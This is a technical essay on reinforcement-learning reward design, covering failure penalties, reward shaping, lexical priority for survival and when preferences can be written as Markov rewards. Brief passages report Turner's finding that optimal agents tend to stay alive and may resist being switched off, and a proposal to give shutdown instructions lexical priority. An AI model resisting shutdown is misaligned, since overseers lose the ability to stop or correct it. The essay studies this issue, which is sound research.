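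Another experiment rewarded correctness in the two best attempts and penalized length only in the two longest. This eliminated extremely long answers and left the success rate almost unchanged. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward of every attempt under GRPO instead made the model collapse into short, poor answers.

OrderGrad isn't an ordinal method, even if all the weight is on one rank. Rescaling the rewards without changing their order doesn't change which attempt is the median of a group, but the objective averages these medians over many groups. Suppose one policy always earns the middle of three reward levels, while another earns the lowest or the highest with equal probability. In groups of three attempts, the second policy's median is also the lowest or the highest with equal probability. Which policy ranks higher therefore depends on whether the middle level is above or below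 the average of the other two, and the order of the levels doesn't determine that.

This dependence on scale also lets the method account for rare failures. If a policy fails in 1% of attempts, 3.9% of groups of four contain a failure. When all the weight is on the lowest rank and success earns a reward of 1, the policy scores 0.96 if failure earns 0 and about −3 if failure earns −100. A policy that earns 0.9 every time scores lower than this policy in the first case but higher in the second.

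## How reward functions rank states and encode failure

A rule that uses only the order of outcomes may not reflect a small chance of death, while the result of averaging outcomes depends on the value assigned to death. In reinforcement learning, designers set that value through the reward function, often as a penalty for failing. Whether the agent can avoid failure for certain largely determines how much the size of that value matters.

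### Three orders in one decision problem

An MDP ranks states by reward and by value, and it ranks the actions available within each state. Suppose an animal at a fork can go to a berry bush or to a meadow, and must then stay there. The bush pays a reward of 6 on the first day and nothing once it is bare. The meadow pays 1 every day. Counting the present day's reward, the values are:

| State | Reward for a day there | Value, γ = 0.9 | Value, γ = 0.5 |
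|---|---|---|---|
| Full bush | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Meadow | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Bare bush | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full bush has the highest reward, but the meadow has the higher value when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The two values are equal when $\gamma$ is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the bush has the higher value when $\gamma$ is 0.5. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore reverses the animal's choice at the fork without changing any rewards.

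The animal needs only the ranking of the actions at the fork to choose between them. If the bush and the meadow were on separate islands, no choice would depend on which had the higher value. Two reward functions can therefore rank states differently by value and still lead to the same behaviour, as long as they rank the actions within each state the same way.

### Changes to rewards that leave choices alone

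In his paper on ordinal rewards, Weng proves that replacing every reward $r$ with $\lambda r + c$, where $\lambda$ is positive, leaves the preferences over policies unchanged. Multiplying by $\lambda$ multiplies every policy's value by $\lambda$. Adding $c$ at every step of an endless process adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's value, which is 30 if $c = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

A reward function with only two levels therefore needs no tuning. If every step of an endless process counts as either failed or not failed, the designer can use 0 and 1, or −40 and 7, and the preferences over policies will be the same. With three levels, such as dead, hungry and fed, the designer can set the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1 but must still choose a number for hungry, and that choice can change which policy is best.

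Weng warns that the result no longer holds if the MDP contains an absorbing state (one the system can't leave) where the agent takes no action. Failure is often such a state. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step it stays alive, because each step uses fuel, and a single reward of −2 if it fails, which ends the process. With $\gamma = 0.9$, living forever has a value of −10, so failing at once is better. If we add 3 to every reward, living forever has a value of 20 and failing at once has a value of 1, so living is better. Any added constant above 8/9 reverses the choice, because an agent that survives receives the constant at every step, while one that fails at once receives it only once.

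According to the 2022 paper *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the best policies if all possible histories from a given state have the same length. Endless tasks and tasks of fixed length meet this condition, but tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal typically don't.

One remedy, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), is to treat the process as continuing forever after it ends, with a reward of 0 at each extra step. Zero then means what an agent earns once its task is over, so adding 3 to the rewards for living but not to these zeros changes the problem. Adding 3 to the zeros as well gives 28 for failing and 20 for living, so failing still earns 8 more, as it did originally. In Stevens's terms, rewards in a process that can end lie on a ratio scale if the designer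 fixes the reward after the end at zero, because only the unit is then arbitrary.

When an agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, positive rewards during the episode encourage it to keep going, and negative rewards encourage it to stop. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) therefore recommends tuning the value of the final state. The designer lowers this value when rewards are positive, to discourage the agent from ending the episode, and raises it when they are negative, to make the agent finish quickly.

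### A safety margin as a reward and as a potential

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping, and a safety margin is an obvious candidate for such a reward. Suppose a cleaning robot can be at its dock, 3 m from a staircase, or beside the stairs, 1 m away. At each step it can stay or move to the other place. A step that ends beside the stairs, where the dirt is, earns 1, and a step that ends at the dock earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts at the dock should go to the stairs and stay there, for a return of 10.

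If the designer adds the margin in metres to the reward, a step that ends at the dock earns 3 and one that ends beside the stairs earns 2. The robot then stays at the dock and never cleans. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such information without changing the best policies. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

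$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole history, almost everything cancels. The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the discounted $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on, so if $\Phi$ is bounded,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy loses the same amount, the potential of the starting state. With the margin as the potential, both of the robot's plans lose 3:

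| Plan, starting at the dock | Task reward only | Margin added as a reward | Margin added as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 30 | −3 |
| Go to the stairs and stay | 10 | 20 | 7 |

Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the order of actions within each state stays the same, but the order of states by value may change. Under the task reward alone, the dock and the stairs are both worth 10 to a robot that follows the best policy. After shaping, the dock is worth 7 and the stairs are worth 9, so the dock ranks lower even though it has the larger safety margin.

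Ng and colleagues also showed that any change other than positive scaling, a constant shift or a potential may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the MDP. Adding a reward of less than half the margin would do no harm in the robot's case, but the designer has to know the task reward and the layout to see this. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential. For example, a robot that earns a reward for each metre it moves away from the stairs, and loses nothing for moving back, can collect rewards by walking to and fro. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps of such a loop may still earn a positive reward with a potential. However, the discounted total of the added rewards is the same for every policy, so the robot gains nothing by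 looping.

If the process can end, the cancellation leaves a final term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$, which depends on where the process ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this term can change the best policy. Suppose the robot can finish in one step at either of two exits, one with a reward of 5 and a margin of 1 m, the other with a reward of 4 and a margin of 3 m. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the final terms are 0.9 and 2.7, which bring the totals to 5.9 and 6.7. Subtracting the starting potential lowers both totals equally, so the robot picks the exit with the lower reward. The standard solution is to set the potential to zero at every end state. The margin is already zero at failure, but the designer has to override it at a safe exit.

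Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its initial estimates of action values. The margin is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and the learner corrects it with experience.

Shaping can use an ordinal ranking safely. Any order-preserving rescaling of the margin gives another valid potential, so badly chosen spacing between ranks can slow learning but can't change which policies are best. Even a potential that ranked the states in reverse would leave the best policies unchanged. Shaping therefore can't make an agent avoid a failure, such as falling down the stairs, if the task reward makes that failure worthwhile.

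### When a finite penalty is enough

Potentials can't make the agent avoid failure, so designers usually add a penalty $p$ for entering the failure set. Massiani and colleagues examine when this works in deterministic systems. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure from every viable state and is the best of the policies that do so. They prove that if there is an upper limit $T$ on how long a doomed system can take to fail, then some finite penalty produces a safe value function, and so does every larger penalty.

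The proof compares what the agent can expect on each side of the edge of the viability kernel. Outside it, the system must pay the penalty within $T$ steps. If $R$ is the highest reward available there, the value of a failed or doomed state is at most

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T},$$

which falls without limit as $p$ grows. Inside the kernel, the agent can always choose to stay safe, and what it earns by doing so doesn't depend on $p$. Once the penalty is large enough, leaving the kernel is therefore always the worse choice. Raising it further changes nothing inside the kernel, because the agent never pays it.

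One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per second while falling, then breaks and receives a penalty. This reward is deliberately misleading. If the shelf is 1 m long, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s, the fall lasts one second, and each second of delay multiplies rewards by about 0.37, then driving from the near edge to the far end is worth −0.99, while falling is worth 0.63 before the penalty. The penalty arrives a second later, so it counts for only 37% of its size. Any penalty above about 4.4 keeps the robot on the shelf, so penalties of 5 and 5 million lead to the same behaviour.

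If the fall takes three seconds, the penalty counts for only 5% of its size, so it must exceed about 39. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when failure is already unavoidable at two states on the same path, it is better to penalize the earlier one. A penalty applied when the robot leaves the shelf would need to be only about 1.9, even for the three-second fall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same comparison to set a penalty applied at every step after failure. The safe action yields at least the lowest reward at every step forever, while the unsafe one yields at most the highest reward until failure and the penalty from then on. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and failure within ten steps, a penalty of about 1.9 per step is enough to give the safe action the higher return.

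The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that can move towards or away from a planet, and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for holding the target position at rest and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite instead earned 1 near the target position at any speed, it could collect rewards in states from which it was bound to fail, and the penalty had to be 111. When it lost reward for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty had to be 136, because some safe paths now lost a lot of reward.

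An agent may also avoid failure that carries no penalty, because it would lose its future rewards by failing. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of MDPs most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps options open. Turner is concerned that AI agents might resist being switched off for this reason. A shutdown that designers regard as harmless can count as failure for the agent, whatever reward it receives for the shutdown itself.

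Above the threshold, a failure penalty is purely ordinal and ranks failing below every way of staying safe. The theorem doesn't cover agents that learn value estimates with neural networks, where an error in the estimate for a doomed state can spread to viable ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for these agents.

### What chance changes

Suppose an agent can take an extra reward of 1 that carries a 1% risk of failure, and failure has a penalty of $p$. The offer's expected value is $1 - 0.01p$, so the agent accepts it if the penalty is below 100 and refuses it if the penalty is above 100. If the risk is 0.1% instead, an agent with a penalty of 200 accepts and one with a penalty of 2,000 refuses, although both would refuse the first offer. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much risk the agent accepts for a given reward, which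 the order of outcomes alone doesn't determine.

A large enough penalty can still make an agent as safe as possible in a particular finite MDP. If some policy is certain to avoid failure, *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient penalty of

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{q\,\gamma^n (1-\gamma)},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward and $q$ is the probability of the least likely path of length $n$. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 1$, it is about 11 if that path is certain and about 1,100 if its probability is 1%.

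Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, cover cases in which no policy is certain to be safe. They count a policy as safe if it makes the probability of failure as low as possible. Their formula for the penalty, in tasks without discounting that end in success or failure, is

$$\left(R_{\max} - R_{\min}\right)\frac{D}{C},$$

or the size of the most negative reward, if that is larger. $D$ is the longest time the process can be expected to last. $C$, the controllability, is roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. The offer with a 1% risk lasts one step, its rewards differ by 1, and accepting it changes the probability of safety by 0.01, so the formula gives 100.

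In the main example, each step subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and the agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or its goal in two. Without randomness, any penalty above 2 sends the agent to the goal. As its actions become less reliable, controllability falls and the formula's penalty grows. If the result of each action is completely random, controllability is zero and no penalty helps, because the agent can't affect where it ends up.

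A designer who doesn't know how small the risks are might choose a very large penalty to be safe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties of up to 5 for entering lava in a small grid world where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own, and found that larger penalties slowed learning. Their algorithm therefore starts with a penalty of zero and raises it as the agent learns, using the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far.

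The safest policy may not be what the designer wants, since people accept small risks for large benefits. One alternative is to set a limit on the probability of failure and maximize reward within it. No penalty may reproduce this choice. Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent has three options:

| Option | Gain | Risk of failure | Worth at p = 90 | Worth at p = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
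| Middle | 4 | 5% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Bold | 10 | 10% | 1 | −1 |

The middle option has the highest gain within the limit, but the agent picks the bold option for every penalty below 100 and the cautious option for every penalty above 100. *Vulcan* (2018) describes a similar MDP with three actions. The agent switches between two of them at a penalty of 125 and never selects the third, which is the best action within the limit.

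An agent allowed to randomize could do even better by tossing a coin to choose between the cautious and bold options, for an average gain of 5 with a 5% risk of failure. The coin toss is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 100, where always choosing the bold option is equally good. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best permitted policy fails deliberately 10% of the time. At the one penalty that makes this policy optimal, failing every time is also optimal. They expect their theorem to extend to systems with disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever happens. If no policy can, they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to harm performance.

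### Putting survival first

Another way to avoid deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals is to give survival lexical priority, which means ranking options by their probability of survival and using other goals only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* derives this order from an axiom called Safety First, which ranks every lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome below every lottery with none.

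This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. If a feast is better than a snack and a snack is better than death, no gamble between the feast and death is exactly as good as the snack.

Without continuity, one number per outcome may not be enough. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that meet the other conditions can be represented by a utility made up of several numbers, compared in order of priority. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no multiple of a lower-priority good adds up to a higher-priority one. For Safety First, two numbers are enough. Each safe outcome gets 0 and its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets −1 and 0. After averaging, the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. Changing the unsafe outcome's second number from 0 to 1,000 wouldn't alter the ranking, because only options with the same risk are compared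 on the second number, and the change would raise it equally for all of them.

Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, turn this order into an algorithm for processes of fixed length. The algorithm works backwards from the end. In each state, it keeps only the actions with the best value for the highest priority, then narrows these to the ones with the best value for the next priority. Suppose survival is the highest priority, and two actions each have a 99% chance of survival but secondary values of 5 and 8. The algorithm picks the action with the value of 8. It would reject a third action with a secondary value of 1,000 if that action's chance of survival were 98.99%.

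In a fixed, finite MDP, a large enough penalty can lead to the same choices as lexical priority. But no single finite penalty does so in every MDP, because each is too small to deter some sufficiently small risk. An infinite penalty deters any risk, however small, but if every option carries some risk, every option is worth minus infinity, and a 1% risk of death ties with a 90% risk. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a limit on worst-case cost, describes the same outcome for ever larger penalties when no policy can meet the limit.

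Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider infinite values for a different purpose, which is to make a robot obey shutdown instructions but otherwise do useful work. A finite bonus for obeying has to exceed everything the robot could gain from its tasks, so it must grow with the number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the robot cannot compare two ways of doing its work, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8. Giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority solves both problems.

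Under lexical priority, a 1% risk still ranks better than a 90% risk, but any reduction in risk outweighs everything else. The ambulance from earlier would drive at whatever speed made a crash least likely, however long the patient had to wait. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a robot that puts "do not kill" above all other instructions might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They think lexical priority is better suited to a shutdown instruction, which is clear and has consequences people can prepare for.

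Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories of this kind are in danger of being irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If the priority applies only when a death is certain, it almost never applies, but if it applies to every risk, however small, it rules out most of ordinary life. A threshold between the two leads to puzzles. With a threshold of 1%, two trips that each carry a 0.6% risk are acceptable separately but not together, because their combined risk is about 1.2%.

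*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One proposal in this debate is to ignore risks below some very small level. Another is to treat nearly equal risks as ties, so that other goals have some influence. But near-ties aren't transitive, so this rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose risks within half a percentage point count as equal, and three options have risks of 1%, 1.4% and 1.8% and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The second beats the first on reward, the third beats the second on reward, and the first beats the third on safety.

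### Living long and never failing

Even a designer who cares only about survival has to decide what the agent should maximize. The simplest reward function pays 1 for each step alive and 0 afterwards. An agent that lives for $T$ steps then has a return of

$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1 - \gamma^{T}}{1 - \gamma},$$

which is its discounted lifetime. This can rank policies differently from the probability of never failing. Compare certain death at step 100 with a coin toss between dying now and living forever:

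| | Certain death at step 100 | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted lifetime, γ = 0.9 | just under 10 | 5 |
| Discounted lifetime, γ = 0.999 | 95 | 500 |
| Probability of never failing | 0% | 50% |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, even certain death after seven steps has a higher value than the coin toss (5.2 versus 5). Most of the extra life that the coin toss offers comes so late that discounting gives it little weight. If certain death comes at step 100 instead, the order changes at a discount factor of about 0.993.

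Replacing the reward for living with a penalty for failing doesn't remove the disagreement. A penalty of 1 at step $T$ has a present value of $-\gamma^{T}$, which ranks policies in the same way as the discounted lifetime. Without discounting, the same penalty would rank policies by their probability of ever failing. The disagreement therefore comes from the discount, which applies to both reward functions.

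If $\gamma$ is the probability that the process continues for another step, then $\gamma^{T}$ is the probability that it is still running when the agent would fail. The discounted lifetime is therefore proportional to the probability that the agent survives until the process ends for some unrelated reason. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the process lasts ten steps on average. Choosing a discount factor for a survival reward therefore sets a horizon, which affects risky choices in the same way as the fixed periods for the foraging animal.

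In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) derives a reward from the probability of surviving a fixed number of steps. The reward for a step is the logarithm of the probability of surviving that step. Probabilities of surviving successive steps multiply and their logarithms add, so the total reward along a known path is the logarithm of the probability of surviving the whole path.

In Yoshida's experiment, an agent moves around a small grid, loses 1% of its battery at each step, and can recharge by eating one of two objects. Eating the other object halves its chance of surviving the step. The chance of survival is highest at a charge of 60% and falls to 20% at charges of 20% and 100%. The reward for battery level is then $-(E - 60)^2/1000$, where $E$ is the charge in percent. The agent learned to survive using this reward. The survival probabilities, rather than the designer's intuition,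 determine how much a unit of charge matters at each level.

When the path is uncertain, the average of the logarithms is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, and the two can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always leads to a path with a 50% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to lead to a path with a 100% chance or one with a 10% chance. The second policy survives more often, 55% of the time, but its average reward is −1.15, against −0.69 for the first, because the logarithm penalizes very dangerous paths out of proportion to their effect on survival. A path with no chance of survival would have a reward of minus infinity, so any chance of taking it would outweigh everything else. Yoshida avoids this by assuming that every state leaves some chance of survival.

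## When preferences can be written as a reward function

Every reward function ranks histories by their return and policies by their expected return, but some clear rankings of histories or policies can't be reproduced by any reward function. When a reward function does exist, its numbers are cardinal, but they can still be derived from a ranking alone if it ranks whole sequences of states instead of single states.

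### Sequences without chance

Suppose a keeper decides how much food an animal gets each day and ranks whole feeding plans. Let (x, y) be a plan with x units on Monday and y on Tuesday, with the same food on all later days. The keeper is indifferent between (1, 6) and (2, 3), and also between (2, 6) and (4, 3). So raising Monday's food from 1 to 2 makes up for cutting Tuesday's from 6 to 3, and raising Monday's food from 2 to 4 makes up for the same cut. If the value of a plan is a sum of daily values, these two increases in Monday's food must add the same value. This follows from the keeper's ranking of plans, without the keeper having to judge how much value an increase adds or consider a gamble.

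A ranking of single days can't do this. It shows only that more food is better, which fits every increasing function.

The economist Gérard Debreu worked out in 1959 when a ranking of sequences can be written as a sum. The main condition is independence between days, which means that if two plans agree on some days, what they share on those days doesn't affect which plan ranks higher. If, in addition, at least three days matter, the possible amounts of food form a continuum, and the ranking is continuous (it has no sudden jumps), then there are functions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ such that the plan with the higher total $v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots$ always ranks higher. The ranking determines these functions except for the choice of a zero for each one and a unit common to all of them.

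Leximin, which compares the worst states first, meets the independence condition but isn't continuous, so no sum represents it. Ranking paths by their worst state alone violates independence, because when two paths share one very bad day, their other days no longer affect the ranking.

Independence allows each day to have its own scale. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Tjalling Koopmans (1960) with the first derivation of discounted utility from conditions on preferences. Koopmans's central condition is stationarity: if two plans share their first day, dropping that day and moving everything else forward by one day leaves their ranking unchanged. The totals $v_2(x_1) + v_3(x_2) + \dots$ and $v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots$ must then rank all plans in the same way. Because additive scales are fixed up to their zeros and a common unit, each $v_{t+1}$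 is $\gamma v_t$ plus a constant, with the same $\gamma$ every time. The ranking therefore has the form

$$U(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} v(x_t),$$

which is the discounted return with $v$ as the reward. For plans that never end, $\gamma$ has to be below 1 to keep the sum finite.

Real preferences may not meet these conditions. Two hungry days in a row may harm an animal more than two hungry days a week apart, in which case the value of food on Tuesday depends on whether the animal ate on Monday. Pitis cites a 2002 review of human choices over time that concluded the discounted model has little empirical support.

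Debreu's theorem is also hard to apply here because it covers outcomes that combine freely, and the states of an MDP don't. If an animal's reserve changes by one unit a day, it can't go from 1 to 4 overnight. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) say this is why they need stronger conditions than earlier work on additive utility.

### A fifth condition for rewards under chance

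Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. It describes a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories.

If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$. One could then define each step's reward as the utility it adds to the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, and an agent would need a perfect memory to compute it. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a fifth condition.

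Write $t \cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by a history drawn from the distribution $A$. The condition, temporal γ-indifference, is that each step $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all distributions $A$ and $B$,

$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the person is indifferent. In words, putting the step in front of both $A$ and $B$ shrinks the difference between them to $\gamma(t)$ times its size.

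For example, let $A$ be a feast, $B$ a snack, and $t$ a day of waiting with $\gamma(t) = 1/2$. One lottery gives a 2/3 chance of waiting for a feast and a 1/3 chance of an immediate snack. The other gives a 2/3 chance of waiting for a snack and a 1/3 chance of an immediate feast. Both have the same chance of a day's wait, so the unpleasantness of waiting cancels out. The first lottery is twice as likely to give the feast, but the wait halves the feast's advantage over the snack, so the two are equally good. If $\gamma(t)$ were 1, the lotteries would be equally good with every chance set to 1/2, because it wouldn't matter which meal came late.

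Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when it has a utility function with $u = 0$ for the empty history and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The equation follows from the conditions by setting $B$ to the empty history and $A$ to the single history $h$, then taking the expected utility of both sides of the indifference. Multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives $u(t \cdot h) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, and $r(t)$ is a name for $u(t)$. The theorem also has a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

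Only the unit of $r$ is arbitrary, because the empty history fixes its zero point. The preferences also determine what kind of sum the agent maximizes. A constant $\gamma(t)$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant value of 1 gives an undiscounted total, and a value of 0 marks the end of an episode. One can calculate $\gamma(t)$ by comparing the utility of taking a step once with the utility of taking it twice, since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$. If eating one berry has a utility of 2 and eating two in a row has a utility of 3.8, then $\gamma(t)$ is 0.9.

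The fifth condition fails if the past changes what someone wants. Suppose an animal normally prefers bread to water, but prefers water after a salty meal. The meal reverses the sign of the difference in value between bread and water, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be negative. The usual remedy is to make thirst part of the state.

Other goals fail one of the original four conditions. One example is the goal with a 5% limit on the risk of failure, from the discussion of penalties. The bold option, with a gain of 10 and a 10% risk, breaks the limit, so it ranks below the cautious option, with no gain and no risk. If each option is replaced with a coin toss between itself and the cautious option, the bold option's coin toss has an average gain of 5 and a 5% risk. This is within the limit, so it ranks higher. Mixing both options equally with the same alternative has reversed their ranking, which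 violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to explain why constrained problems have no equivalent reward function in general.

### Discounts that vary, and goals that depend only on the end

Pitis had already argued that a fixed discount factor is too restrictive. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to several plans that switch paths. These utilities look reasonable, but no three-state MDP with a fixed discount factor reproduces them all. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards that fit the best policy reverse the order of two of the paths, giving them values of −30 and −20.

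Pitis's conditions lead to a discount factor that depends on the state and the action. It can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as future rewards are discounted in the long run. An MDP with a fixed discount factor can still match the utility of the best policy, but it may give other policies the wrong utility.

Pitis ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, whereas Bowling and colleagues rank distributions over histories. A history that passed close to danger doesn't show how the agent would have coped if the danger had arrived. Someone who cares about this would have to make an extra assumption before ranking histories, but a policy already specifies how the agent would respond.

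Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add progressively stronger conditions to the four conditions for lotteries. The weakest, memorylessness, requires that a shared past never affect the ranking of what comes next. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it. A multiplier of 0.9 could represent a step that 10% of animals don't survive. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth condition if the multiplier $\gamma(t)$ may exceed 1. A stronger condition, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, so the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards.

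The strongest, path-obliviousness, applies when only the starting and final states matter. If some state can reach all the others, the utility of a history from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$u = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

for some function $\phi$ of the state. An animal that goes from reserve 2 down to 1 and up to 3 is exactly as well off as one that goes straight from 2 to 3. This is the theorem closest to a ranking of states, since $\phi$ ranks them, but $\phi$ is fixed up to a zero and a unit. Even someone who cares only about the final state therefore needs cardinal numbers if chance is involved.

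The formula looks like the shaping reward with $\gamma = 1$. However, designers set a shaping potential to zero at every end state, while here the end state's potential is the entire objective.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start with tasks instead of conditions on preferences. They consider three ways to specify a task in a finite environment with a fixed discount factor:

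- a set of acceptable policies, which must all have the same value from the starting state, with every other policy lower;
- a partial order on policies, which their values must respect;
- a partial order on histories of a fixed length, which their returns must respect.

For each kind, some task in some environment has no Markov reward function. Their main example has two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms and can leave the light on or off in each. The acceptable policies leave it on in exactly one room. Let $x$ be the discounted total the robot earns in the first room, and $y$ the total in the second, each depending on what it does with the light there. The values of the four policies satisfy

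$$(x_{\text{on}} + y_{\text{off}}) + (x_{\text{off}} + y_{\text{on}}) = (x_{\text{on}} + y_{\text{on}}) + (x_{\text{off}} + y_{\text{off}}).$$

The acceptable policies are on the left and the unacceptable ones on the right. Since the two sides are equal, the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. The reward for the second room would have to depend on what the robot did in the first, and a Markov reward can't do this unless the state records it. The task "always move in the same direction" in a grid has the same problem.

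A reward function also cannot express a task that specifies what to do in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so they earn the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies with the same distribution over histories rank equally.

Requiring acceptable policies to tie makes some tasks harder to express. Suppose the robot must leave the light on in at least one room. If the three acceptable policies have equal values, the equation forces the fourth to have the same value. But if the acceptable policies only need to be better than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each light left on is enough.

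Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. A policy's value is the sum of each step's reward multiplied by the discounted frequency of that step, so every requirement on how policies compare is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare them with policies that differ from one of them by a single action. The computation takes polynomial time, but a version that limits rewards to finitely many values is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves it. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

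In their first experiment, Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. A suitable function existed more often when the acceptable policies didn't have to have equal value, and less often when they differed more from one another. So tasks that no reward function can express are not limited to contrived examples, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything a person would want.

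The second experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. Only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire took a safe action at right angles to the way forward and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, an agent that learned from a reward function designed for this task quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's final policy differed slightly, on average, from the acceptable ones.

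A reward function can easily express a preference for a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the designer can assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. This is little help to a designer who doesn't know the best policy in advance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments. The reward function must therefore also rank imperfect policies correctly, since the algorithm will usually end up with one of them.

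### Several aims, and aversion to risk

By this stricter standard, Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum. Suppose an animal can take a path that yields 10 in food and nothing in warmth, or one that yields 10 in warmth and nothing in food. Choosing by a coin toss yields an average of 5 in each. Scoring each policy by the lower of its two expected totals gives the coin toss 5 and each path 0. But any single reward function gives the coin toss the average value of the two paths, which can't be higher than both.

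The theorem also rules out lexical priority, except in trivial cases. This is consistent with the earlier result that a large enough penalty can lead to the same choices as lexical priority in a fixed, finite MDP. The penalty makes the same policy best, but large gains can still outweigh small risks when some of the other policies are compared with each other.

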